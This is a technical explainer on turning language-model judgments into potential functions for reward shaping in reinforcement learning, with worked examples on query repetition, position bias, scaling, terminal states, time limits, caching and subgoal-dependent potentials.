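To help the weaker models, Lin and colleagues asked about each pair more than once. They chose Mixtral because its answers were the least consistent, and asked it five times about each of 1,800 pairs in NoLock, 2,200 in Lock, and 1,000 each in Reacher and Inverted Pendulum, where a cart balances a pole. On average over five training runs, differences based on five queries gave faster learning and higher rewards than differences based on one query or raw scores based on one or five. The improvement was largest in Lock. They didn't test asking only once per pair about five times as many pairs, which would also let the network average out errors.

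A second experiment used artificial labels for MultiLock. The researchers made up to ten copies of the correct rankings and randomly flipped labels in each copy, leaving between 60% and 90% correct. They tested 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 copies, according to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), a master's thesis that includes the same work. At 60% accuracy, returns were about 0 with one copy and close to the optimum with ten. At high accuracy, two copies could be enough. Each curve averages only three training runs, but the improvement at 60% accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

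### Does disagreement lead to zero reward?

Lin and colleagues explain these results by arguing that an inconsistent model produces an uninformative reward instead of a misleading one. If its answers about two states split evenly, the two scores become equal and the difference between them is zero. (With exact shaping, the small term −(1 − γ)Φ remains, as it does within a group of states.)

This follows from the log-odds formula for an isolated pair. It also holds for every pair in a chain without loops, because each gap then affects only the answers about its own pair. The proof in the paper's appendix considers one pair and ignores comparisons of either state with a third, which can widen the gap between the two scores. Suppose the designer asks ten times about each pair in the running example.

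| Comparison | Answers for the later state |
|---|---|
| No key or key held | 6 of 10 |
| Key held or door open | 5 of 10 |
| No key or door open | 9 of 10 |

If we set the score of "no key" to 0, the best fit is 0.89 for "key held" and 1.33 for "door open". The fit puts "door open" 0.44 above "key held" even though the model's answers were evenly split between them. This gap comes from indirect evidence, because "door open" beat "no key" more often than "key held" did. Here the resulting order is correct, but if the 6 and 9 wins against "no key" were swapped, the scores of "key held" and "door open" would swap too, and the agent would lose reward for opening the door.

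Grid worlds contain many loops that link states, because an agent can walk around a block of cells and return to where it started. The scoring network also links states, since changing its weights to fit one pair changes the scores of similar states. When Lin and colleagues trained a network on evenly split answers for every pair in MultiLock, all the scores came out equal. When they split only the answers that involved one area, the scores outside it still rose correctly towards the goal. It is therefore reasonable to expect evenly split answers to produce roughly equal scores when an uncertain region has few confident comparisons around it, but this is not guaranteed for each pair.

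Combining the answers into one fixed score per state guarantees that an agent can't gain reward by going around a loop of states, even if the model's preferences are circular. For example, if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, the three states get equal scores. If the agent instead received a reward for every step the model judged an improvement, it could gain reward by cycling through the three states.

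### Separate rankings for a team of agents

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, extends the method to several agents that work together. Two joint states are hard for a language model to rank if, between them, one agent has done something useful and another something harmful. The researchers therefore query the model about one agent at a time, calling it "ego" and the others "teammate", and ask whether that agent's action helped the team. Each agent's reward is the change in its own score. Agents with the same job share one scoring network.

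The researchers ran experiments on three tasks. In Two-Switch, two agents must operate two switches to unlock a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent clears rubble so that another can reach injured people. In Pistonball, five pistons push a ball across the screen. The networks learned from 4,400 pairs in Two-Switch, 2,000 for each agent in Victim-Rubble and 1,000 in Pistonball.

With one query per pair, GPT-4o's rankings led to the best possible return in Two-Switch, while Llama-3.1 8B's rankings produced no useful policy. In Victim-Rubble, rankings from all the models led to the best return, and training was much faster than with a reward for the team's results. A second query about each pair raised a compressed version of Llama-3.1 70B to the best return in Two-Switch, but made little difference in Pistonball, where the model had already done well. Repetition also helped with artificial labels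 that contained random errors. In Two-Switch, four labels per pair led to the best return at 80% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, four labels per pair produced some useful policies, while one label per pair had failed.

The reward is the difference in score between states, except that an agent that stays still always gets zero. This presumably stops it from earning a reward for a teammate's work, but it also means that gains and losses no longer always cancel. Suppose a teammate shuts a door and lowers a waiting agent's score from 0.7 to 0.4. The waiting agent gets zero instead of losing 0.3, then earns 0.3 when it reopens the door. Two agents that can repeat this could collect the same gain repeatedly.

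### Errors that repeat

The artificial labels in both studies had independent errors, which is the best case for repetition. If each answer has a 60% chance of being correct regardless of the others, a majority vote becomes more accurate as answers are added. But if a model's accuracy is 60% because it always ranks 60% of the pairs correctly and the other 40% incorrectly, repeating the question does not make the majority vote more accurate.

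| Answers per pair | Correct majority, independent errors | Correct majority, same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% |

Real models fall somewhere in between. Mixtral's improvement with five queries suggests that a good part of its errors were random, but its answers were also the most inconsistent, so it had the most room to improve. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't distinguish between the two cases. It treats every answer as independent evidence, so five identical wrong answers produce a larger gap in the wrong direction than one does.

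The question about transitions can itself cause a repeated error, because it always presents the states in the order the agent visited them. A model that tends to answer "yes" will approve of most transitions. If the agent sometimes takes a step in reverse, the approvals conflict and the gap between the two states shrinks towards zero. If the agent can't undo the step, the approvals all favour the later state, which is right for opening a door that stays open but wrong for falling into a pit.

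### Asking in both orders

The model may also favor one position in the prompt on every call, which the designer can detect by asking each question in both orders. Suppose "door open" is the better state, and the model picks it over "key held" 95% of the time when it comes first but only 30% of the time when it comes second. If the prompt always puts it second, a single answer is wrong 70% of the time, and a majority of five answers is wrong 84% of the time. If the designer instead asks once in each order, the model will usually pick the first state both times, and the two answers will contradict each other.

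When both conflicting labels go into the Bradley–Terry fit, they count as an even split, so the two states get equal scores unless other comparisons separate them. Swapping the order turns a consistent error into a disagreement, which the fit can handle. For a model as strongly biased toward the second image as Ovis2, using both orders is much safer than repeating one.

If the designer can read the model's probabilities, conflicting answers still contain useful information. In the example, the average probability of "door open" over the two orders is 62.5%, so the combined answer is correct. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much averaging helps when Llama-3.1-8B chooses between two texts or declares a tie. When they took the most likely answer in each order and then combined the two, accuracy was 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. When they averaged the probabilities before taking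 the most likely answer, accuracy rose to 73.1% and 78.1%. The model's bias towards a position was often strong enough to decide the answer, but it was weaker when the worse text was in that position.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also adds up the probabilities from both orders, and compares this with the common practice of recording a tie whenever the two orders disagree. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, adding the probabilities reduced the share of response sets with contradictory comparisons from 15.22% to 4.40%. Most of the contradictions had come from ties, for example when the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. When the judge scored each response separately, using a finer scale and probability-weighted averages reduced the share of pairs whose scores contradicted the direct comparison from 23.32% to 14.89%.

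A fit can also estimate the effect of order explicitly. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, by Butler and Whelan, discusses extensions of the model that allow for order effects and ties. The simplest version adds a constant c to the score difference in favour of whichever state comes first. In the example, the log-odds for "door open" are 2.94 when it comes first and −0.85 when it comes second. If these equal d + c and d − c, where d is the score difference in favour of "door open", then d is 1.05 and c is 1.90. This d is larger than the 0.51 that corresponds to the average probability of 62.5%, because the order effect shrinks the estimated preference when the probabilities are averaged.

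If two calls per pair are too many, the designer can ask about each pair once, with the states in random order. Some labels will still be wrong, but the error no longer always favours the same state, so it partly averages out across the pairs a network learns from. The learned gaps between states will still be smaller than they should be.

Swapping the order of the two states doesn't correct a model's mistakes about the task. If a model wrongly treats the key as useless, it will choose the wrong state in both orders, and its answers will look consistent. Rewording the question or using a second language model can reveal such an error only if the new answers don't repeat it. Liu and colleagues found that the best way to combine answers from several models depended on both the task and the set of models used as judges.

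## How large should the potential be, and what should terminal states get?

Combining the model's answers gives one number per state, but these numbers may not suit the task's reward. Bradley–Terry scores, for example, have an arbitrary zero point and can be any size. The designer can scale or shift the numbers without changing which policies are optimal, provided that the potential of terminal states stays at zero, but the choice affects how fast the agent learns. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a safe range for the potential is 0 to about 0.9.

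### Scale

The size of the potential matters only relative to the task reward, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes this for standard Q-learning.

A very small potential has little effect on an agent whose value estimates are noisy. Suppose the designer divides the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 by 100. With γ = 0.9, picking up the key then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.0026. This could influence an agent whose value table starts at zero, but a neural network's estimates don't start at zero. In their 2025 study of shaping, Müller and Kudenko sampled the estimates of untrained networks on two control tasks and found that they usually lay between −1 and 1. A difference of 0.0026 hardly affects which action such a network ranks highest.

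If potentials are very large, the agent can receive a negative reward the first time it reaches the goal. The goal's potential is 0, so entering it from a state with potential Φ earns 1 − Φ. If no potential exceeds 0.9, this reward is at least 0.1. If potentials go up to 2, it can be −1.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the learning rate is 1, all value estimates start at zero, and "door open" has a potential of 2. Entering the goal gives a shaped reward of −1, while waiting gives 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02. A greedy agent that has tried both prefers to wait, and its estimate for waiting falls below −1 only after 69 waits. In a larger task, it would also try every other action whose estimate is still near zero before returning to the goal.

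The optimal action values are −1 for entering and −1.01 for waiting. They differ by 0.01, as they would without shaping. If the potential were 100, the values would be −99 and −99.01, and a network would need to be accurate to about one part in ten thousand to choose correctly.

Müller and Kudenko turn this into bounds. If value estimates start at zero, the potential of every ordinary state should lie between the task reward for an ordinary step and the reward for reaching the goal, here between 0 and 1. The upper bound makes reaching the goal look good the first time it happens, and the lower bound makes ending the episode anywhere else look bad. If every step, including the last, has a reward of −1, the two bounds are equal and no potential satisfies both.

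In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) measured how the scale of the potential affects learning on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, so returns lie between −100 and 0. They scaled a potential based on the car's height to maximum values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a range close to the best values they had found by tuning. Even within this range, the scale strongly affected learning. These maximum values are comparable to the spread of the returns, which suggests using that spread as a starting point for other tasks.

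To avoid tuning the scale, they trained 16 learners on the same experience, one without shaping and the others with three potentials at five scales each. The learners voted on each action. Even with scales from 1 to 10,000, the vote did as well as a vote among learners with tuned scales. The agent collected this experience by acting at random, so the result doesn't show how scale affects an agent that explores by following its own estimates.

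### Adding a constant

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for an ordinary step by

γc − c = −(1 − γ)c.

The step into a terminal state changes by −c, because the potential there stays at zero. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted changes add up to

−(1 − γ)c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²) − γⁿ⁻¹c = −c.

Every policy therefore loses the same amount, however long its episodes are.

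*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that subtracting a constant from the reward made Q-learning much faster in a small task with one rewarded goal. The subtraction works like starting with optimistic estimates, because untried actions look good by comparison. But the last step needs a larger change. Müller and Kudenko point out that using the same constant there can change the best policy, as can subtracting a running mean.

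Suppose γ is 0.99, the goal is 30 steps away, and a pit beside the start ends the episode without a reward. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward lowers the return for reaching the goal by 2.60, from 0.75 to −1.85. Jumping into the pit is now better, with a return of −0.1. A constant potential of 10 also subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step except the last, where it subtracts 10. The return is then −10 for the pit and −9.25 for the goal, so the goal is still better by 0.75.

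A well-chosen constant can correct for the agent's starting estimates. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update moves an action's estimate towards the shaped reward plus γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 1 and γ = 0.95, for example, this threshold is 0.05, so a step towards the goal that earns a shaped reward of 0.03 lowers the estimate.

Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential so that the reward for an ordinary step rises by

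b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the task reward for such a step. This corresponds to c = −b/(1 − γ). In the example, b is 0.05 and c is −1. If each step costs 1 and the estimates start at zero, b is 1 and c is −20, which is also the return from never finishing.

They tested different values of b with Q-learning in a grid environment and with a neural network on two control tasks. In one of these, Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

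| Task | Reward per ordinary step | b from the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward at the goal | 0 | −0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on Q₀ | Only the matching b led to the best route within 250,000 steps |
| Grid, cost per step | −1 | 0.95, 1 or 1.05, depending on Q₀ | Only the matching b sped up learning, but some runs got stuck |
| Cart Pole | 1 | about −1 | Zero or negative b beat no shaping; positive b failed |
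| Mountain Car | −1 | about 1 | 1 worked best, 0 also worked, other values were unreliable |

The potential on the grid used the exact distance to the goal, so even perfect guidance failed when the offset was wrong. The networks were less sensitive to the exact offset, perhaps because their estimates for unvisited states change during training. If the only reward is at the goal and the estimates start near zero, no shift is needed.

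### Gaps that are too small

A positive potential has the drawback that a small improvement can earn a negative reward. An increase of δ from a state with potential Φ earns a positive shaping reward only if

δ > (1 − γ)Φ/γ.

At Φ = 0.7, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than 0.007 for γ = 0.99, or 0.078 for γ = 0.9. If the designer has divided a task into 20 groups with potentials 0.05 apart, a learner with γ = 0.9 gets a negative shaping reward for moving up one group near the goal. This penalty is smaller than the one for waiting, but actions the agent hasn't tried look better than either.

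Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using 32 to the power of Φ as the potential. The increase in the original Φ needed for a positive shaping reward is then the same in every state, about 0.003 for γ = 0.99 and 0.030 for γ = 0.9. The new potential runs from 1 to 32 as Φ runs from 0 to 1, so if the goal reward is 1, the designer has to scale the potential down, which doesn't change the increase needed.

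Matching the potential to the true values doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary step forward then earns zero, as the first section showed. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways of assigning potentials to the states of a successful attempt with n steps. One option was γⁿ⁻ᵗ for step t, which is nearly the true value when the reward comes at the end. After testing them, the researchers chose t/n, which gives a positive reward for each step forward as long as t is below γ/(1 − γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99.

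### Ways to normalize the scores

The next table compares four ways to put scores on a scale from 0 to 0.9. The first uses the progress scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The other three use the Bradley–Terry scores 0, 0.89 and 1.33 from the example with ten answers per pair. The last two columns show the shaping rewards for γ = 0.9.

| Method | No key | Key held | Door open | Picking up the key | Opening the door |
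|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds in the prompt | 0.090 | 0.360 | 0.630 | 0.234 | 0.207 |
| Sigmoid | 0.450 | 0.638 | 0.712 | 0.124 | 0.003 |
| Ranks | 0 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0 | 0.602 | 0.900 | 0.542 | 0.208 |

With **fixed bounds**, the prompt defines 0 as the start and 1 as completion, and the designer multiplies the model's answers by 0.9. A new state can be scored without information about other states. However, the model may use only part of the range, which makes the differences in potential between states small.

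The **sigmoid**, 1/(1 + e^−u), maps any score u to a number between 0 and 1, so no outlier can exceed the limit. Müller and Kudenko used it, with a factor of 0.9, in their robot experiments. It compresses scores far from zero, so the result depends on the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley–Terry fit. In the table, this almost eliminates the reward for opening the door. Subtracting the mean score, 0.74, and tripling the results before applying the sigmoid gives potentials of 0.09, 0.55 and 0.77, and opening the door then earns 0.14.

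**Ranks** ignore the size of the scores, so a single extreme value can't distort the others. Ranks suit Bradley–Terry scores whose gaps mostly reflect how the designer handled unanimous answers. But they enlarge tiny differences that may be noise, and a new state has no rank until the designer inserts it among the old ones.

**Minimum and maximum.** The designer scores a fixed set of reference states, from the start to near completion, then rescales each state's score by subtracting the set's minimum and dividing by its range. This keeps the relative gaps between scores within the range and also works for new states. The designer clips any score outside the range to the nearest limit. One extreme reference score can compress the rest. If a misread state in the set scored 5, the potential of "door open" would fall from 0.9 to 0.24. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles of a larger set as the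 limits reduces this risk. The designer should calculate the limits once, because updating them during training would change the potential of every state.

Ranks or fixed bounds are usually enough for a handful of abstract states. A fixed reference set is better when new states keep appearing and the gaps between scores are informative.

### Where the task ends

As the first section showed, an episode that ends in state sₙ leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return, so Grześ sets Φ(sₙ) to zero.

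His example has two terminal states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the agent gets a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

A language model can easily create such a situation, because a failure may look like progress. Suppose that, beyond the open door, the goal is four steps away and a pit is one step away. Falling into the pit ends the episode without a reward. Given a description saying that the agent has used the key, opened the door and fallen into a pit near the goal, the model scores this state at 0.9. The designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but forgets to do the same at the pit.

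Suppose γ = 0.9, "door open" has a potential of 0.7, and the model mistakenly gives the pit a potential of 0.9. Jumping into the pit earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11, while walking to the goal earns 0.729 − 0.7 = 0.029, so the best policy is to jump. If the pit's potential is also set to zero, jumping earns −0.7, and the model's mistake has no effect because the code never uses its score for the pit.

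Giving every ending the same non-zero potential works only without discounting, as Grześ confirms in a separate proof. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at both endings, the pit yields 9 and the goal yields 0.73 + 6.56 = 7.29, so the agent again prefers the pit because it is nearer.

The code also has to subtract the last potential on the final step, even though there is no next state whose potential it could add. Grześ, who had proposed skipping the shaping term on this step in earlier work, shows that doing so leaves γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) in the return, so the agent can gain by ending the episode from a highly scored state.

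A few methods keep the potential at the end of an episode and restore the guarantee in another way. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) restores it through the rest of its training procedure. If reaching the goal doesn't end the episode, as in the robot tasks described earlier, the goal is an ordinary state and keeps its potential.

### Where only the time runs out

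Many training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. In some tasks the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes. In others it exists only during training, to give the agent fresh starts, and the finished agent is supposed to carry on past it.

If the time limit exists only during training, the learner should add its estimate of the last state's future value, as it does after any other step. The last state must then keep its usual potential, Φ(s′), because shaping lowers the state's value by that amount and the shaping term has to add it back.

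Suppose γ = 0.9 and time runs out while the agent waits in "door open". The state's potential is 0.7, so its shaped value is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The table shows the value the learner would assign to this wait.

| Potential at the time limit | Learner adds future value | Learner adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.07 + 0.27 = 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Set to zero | −0.70 + 0.27 = −0.43 | −0.70 |

The correct value is 0.20 if the agent could have continued, because waiting is worth 0.9 before shaping. It is −0.70 if the task is really over, because waiting is worth nothing. The other two combinations are wrong in both cases. Setting the potential to zero while still adding future value penalizes the agent for being in a promising state when time runs out.

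Grześ writes that the potential should be zero at a time limit too, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct for a learner that treats the limit as terminal, but it can hurt learning when the limit isn't part of the task. Setting the potential to zero there explains why some of Müller and Kudenko's runs got stuck on the grid with a penalty per step. A constant of −20 in the potential adds 20 to the reward for any step that ends an episode, including one that runs out of time, so the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

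Pardo and colleagues tested ways of handling time limits without shaping. When the learner added future value at the limit, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000. The learner that added future value reached far more targets than the one that didn't. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from this change, particularly on two simulated robots whose episodes often reach the limit.

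If the time limit is part of the task, the potential at the end should be zero. The agent also needs to know how much time is left, because the same state can be worth a lot early in the episode and nothing at the end. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a jump that earns a reward of 1 but leads into a trap where the agent loses 1 per step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn if it doesn't know how much time is left.

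Some learners, such as GRPO, never estimate future value, so for them reaching a time limit is the same as reaching a terminal state. If the potential there is not set to zero, shaping adds γᴴΦ(s_H) to the return after H steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) attributes this bias to the finite length of practical training episodes. With γ = 0.99, the added term is 61% of the final potential after 50 steps but less than 1% after 500.

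## How is the potential kept a fixed function of state?

Even with the exact formula, the shaping terms may fail to cancel if the model answers differently on each call, if its answer depends on something besides the state (such as the agent's current subgoal), or if the designer retrains or replaces the model during training. The first problem mostly adds noise, but the other two can change which policy is best. Small changes to the code restore the cancellation in each case.

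### A new answer on every call

If the code calls the model each time it needs a potential, the answer for state s is Φ(s) + e, where Φ(s) is the model's average score for s and e is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the distribution of answers depends only on the state, the average shaping term for a move from s to s′ is exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The optimal policies depend only on average rewards, so they stay the same.

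The noise can still be large. Each step needs two answers, one for the state the agent enters and one for the state it leaves. State sₖ therefore gets an error aₖ on arrival and a separate error dₖ on departure. Over an endless episode, these errors change the return by

−d₀ + γ(a₁ − d₁) + γ²(a₂ − d₂) + …

The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of this sum is

σ²(1 + 2γ² + 2γ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²).

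With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 99.5 and its square root is about 10. If σ is 0.15, the return has a random error of about 1.5, which is more than the whole task reward of 1.

The code can avoid most of this error by calling the model once when the agent enters a state and keeping the answer until the agent leaves. Then aₖ equals dₖ in every state and only −d₀ remains, an error of 0.15.

| When the code calls the model | Error in one shaping term | Error in the return |
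|---|---|---|
| On arrival and again on departure | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| On arrival only | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Once per state, keeping the answer for good | Same on every visit | Same in every episode from s₀ |

The second method mainly helps learners that add up rewards over many steps. Q-learning uses one shaping term at a time, and the error in a single term is the same for the first two methods.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tested an extreme form of the second method. A Q-learning agent in a maze received a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Each time the agent entered a square, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50, and it used the same number when the agent left. Over 100 repeats, the agents still learned the best route, which takes 41 steps, but more slowly than agents without shaping. Agents also learned the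 best route when the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Devlin and Kudenko describe pure noise as worse than this bias, because moving away from the goal is sometimes correct in a maze.

The guarantee for average rewards fails if a state's average score depends on whether the agent is entering or leaving it. This can happen if the model scores both states in one prompt that always puts the new state second. Suppose the model scores whichever state comes second 0.05 too high on average. The agent then earns an extra 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 at every step, so waiting forever earns it an extra 4.95. It will prefer waiting to a task reward of 1. Scoring each state in a separate call prevents this.

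### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Hydari and Iqbal point out that the random seed controls only the random draw, so fixing it doesn't remove the rounding differences that grouping requests causes at temperature zero.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these differences. They ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and the number of requests processed together. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. For the two models that don't write out long chains of thought, it was below 2 points.

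In one of their examples, the texts diverged because the most probable word changed between runs. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. A long explanation contains many points where the top words are nearly tied, so a score given after an explanation is harder to reproduce than a score given alone.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduces the variation. Some remains because the probabilities shift too, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. On a scale from 0 to 5, moving 3 percentage points of probability from "2" to "3" changes the potential by 0.006. If the potential used only the most likely score, a change from "2" to "3" would move it by 0.2.

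A designer who runs the model locally can reduce the variation by changing how the model runs. Yuan and colleagues almost eliminated it by calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that makes results independent of how the server groups requests, although it processes fewer requests per second. A designer who uses a commercial service usually can't make these changes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of calls to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds still produced occasional differences. Storing each answer in a cache for reuse is simpler, because the model then has to score each state only once.

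### Building the cache

Caching the model's answers also preserves their errors. If the stored scores put two states in the wrong order, the order stays wrong throughout training, whereas new answers on every call would at least be right on average. It is therefore better to average several answers before storing the result.

The cache looks up each potential by a key, which should contain everything that can affect the answer.

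| Part of the key | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Caption, in a standard form | Two potentials for one state because of word order or spacing |
| Full prompt, including the task | Reusing a score from a different question or goal |
| Model, version and provider | Mixing scores from different models without noticing |
| Temperature, number of answers and averaging method | Mixing single answers with averages |

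The standard form can be as simple as lower-case text with the facts in alphabetical order. "The door is locked. The agent holds the key." and the same two sentences in reverse order then share one entry. The lookup key should include the provider because, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the same open model can perform differently on different services.

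If there are at most a few hundred captions, the designer can fill the cache before training. Otherwise the agent will sometimes enter a state that isn't in the cache, and the simplest solution is to pause until the model returns a score. Some designers may prefer to continue with a temporary value of 0. Suppose the code uses 0 when the agent first opens the door, but the model returns a score of 0.7 before the agent leaves that state. With γ = 0.9, the agent misses the 0.63 it should have received on arrival and still loses 0.7 when it leaves. The code can avoid this by keeping the temporary value for the whole first visit.

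Training programs often run many copies of the environment in parallel, and two may reach the same new state at once. Both then call the model and may get different answers. The cache should keep the first answer to arrive and return it to both copies.

The code also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable number. Hounwanou and colleagues' code moves any score outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. They warn that the shaping may no longer be strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of replies are malformed or out of range, but this depends on how the code handles those replies. Limiting a stored score to a range, or storing a fixed substitute such as 0 after a few failed attempts, keeps the shaping potential-based because each state still has a single potential, even though that potential may be wrong.

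Skipping the shaping term can change the optimal policy. Suppose the model never returns a usable score for "no key", and the code gives no shaping reward for moves into or out of that state. In the example where the agent can start over after opening the door, picking up the key then earns 0 and so does starting over, while opening the door still earns 0.23. With γ = 0.9, repeating this loop forever gives a discounted return of 0.76. Finishing the task gives only 0.45, even with a task reward of 1, so the agent keeps starting over.

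### When the score depends on a subgoal

Hounwanou and colleagues use a potential Φ(s, g) that depends on both the environment state s and the current subgoal g. A language model first writes a plan, which is a list of subgoals. A program tracks the current subgoal and moves on to the next when the agent completes it. The potential is based on the model's score of how close the agent is to completing g. The agent also sees g when it chooses an action.

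This can work if we treat the pair (s, g) as the state. When the agent arrives in s′ and the subgoal changes to g′, the code should add γΦ(s′, g′), because it will subtract Φ(s′, g′) on the next step. But the formula in the paper, and the algorithm based on it, add γΦ(s′, g), which still uses the old subgoal. Each change of subgoal therefore leaves

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

Suppose the agent picks up the key. The model scores this state at 1 for "pick up the key" and at 0.1 for the next subgoal, "open the door". With γ = 0.9, the leftover is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, a bonus almost as large as the task reward.

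This bonus can change the best policy. In the earlier example with a side door, the short route was worth 0.9 and the route with the key 0.81. The bonus raises the value of the route with the key to at least 1.62, so the agent fetches a key it doesn't need. Longer plans add more bonuses. When Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5 14B write plans for 20 grid tasks, the plans averaged eight subgoals, which allows seven changes of subgoal. The system can also write new plans during an episode, so an agent might earn a bonus for the same subgoal twice.

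Their proof of policy invariance assumes that the potentials cancel, which is true only while the subgoal stays the same.

The correction is to update the subgoal before calculating the arrival potential. However, the exact term then gives poor guidance. If the agent's score was 0.8 just before it picked up the key, picking it up earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.71, because the agent has only just started on the new subgoal. A better potential also counts completed subgoals, for example

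Φ = (completed subgoals + score for the current one) / (number of subgoals).

With three subgoals, picking up the key raises the potential from 0.8/3 to 1.1/3 and gives a shaping reward of 0.063. If the model rewrites the plan during an episode, the state must also include the new plan.

The three-state check by Hounwanou and colleagues, described in the first section, couldn't reveal this error because it had no subgoals. The task has two ordinary states, s₀ and s₁, and a terminal state, s₂. Moving forward leads from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂, with a reward of 1 for the last move. Staying gives a reward of −0.1 and leads back to s₀. With γ = 0.9, the best return from s₀ is 0.9.

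The terminal state kept its potential in this check, which did no harm when every state had a potential of 1. The next table shows the effect of giving the terminal state a potential of −3 and the others 0.

| Policy | No shaping | Potential 1 everywhere | Terminal potential −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward in both states | 0.90 | 0.71 | −1.53 |
| Forward in s₀, stay in s₁ | −0.47 | −1.47 | −0.47 |
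| Stay in s₀ | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

In the last column, the best policy walks back and forth and never reaches the goal. Any terminal potential below about −1.7 has this effect. Scores between 0 and 1 can't cause it in this task, but the paper claims the result for any bounded potential.

The paper's only training experiment, the DoorKey pilot described earlier, doesn't test the shaping because the researchers had switched it off. Ordinary PPO succeeded in 28.1% of its final episodes and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals (5% to 65% and 0% to 14%). The agent with subgoals never got past its first one, so the faulty step in the formula would have had no effect even with shaping on.

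### Histories and actions

A model may need information about earlier events. For example, a picture of a closed drawer doesn't show whether the robot has already put the cup inside. *World Potential Model* therefore gives its model the agent's history as input for choosing a milestone.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) describe an early potential of this kind in *PixL2R*. They trained a network to judge whether a video of a simulated robot matches a description such as "push the green button". During reinforcement learning, the network scored the whole episode so far, from −1 for a clear mismatch to 1 for a clear match, and the robot received the discounted difference between successive scores. They report much faster learning on 16 robot scenarios that were hard to learn from the task reward alone.

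The shaping terms still cancel, because each point in an episode has exactly one history. The code adds that history's score on one step and subtracts the same score on the next. The potential has to be zero when the episode ends, as usual.

When the potential depends on the history, caching scores is of little use because long histories almost never repeat. The agent may also not see the history that determines its reward. Suppose the model scores "key held" at 0.6 after a quick search and 0.2 after a slow one, and scores "door open" at 0.9 after either. The shaping reward for opening the door is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 after the quick search and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 after the slow one. An agent that sees only the current state can't tell which search happened, so the difference looks like noise. A short summary of the history, such as a list of completed subgoals, reduces both problems if the model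 and the agent both receive it.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes another method for bonuses that depend on history and aren't differences of potentials. The agent receives the bonuses as usual, and on the last step the code subtracts their discounted total. With raw scores, this subtraction is very large. An agent that receives 0.7 on each of 100 steps with γ = 0.99 loses about 120 on the last one. Differences of potentials are easier to learn from because they subtract each potential one step after adding it.

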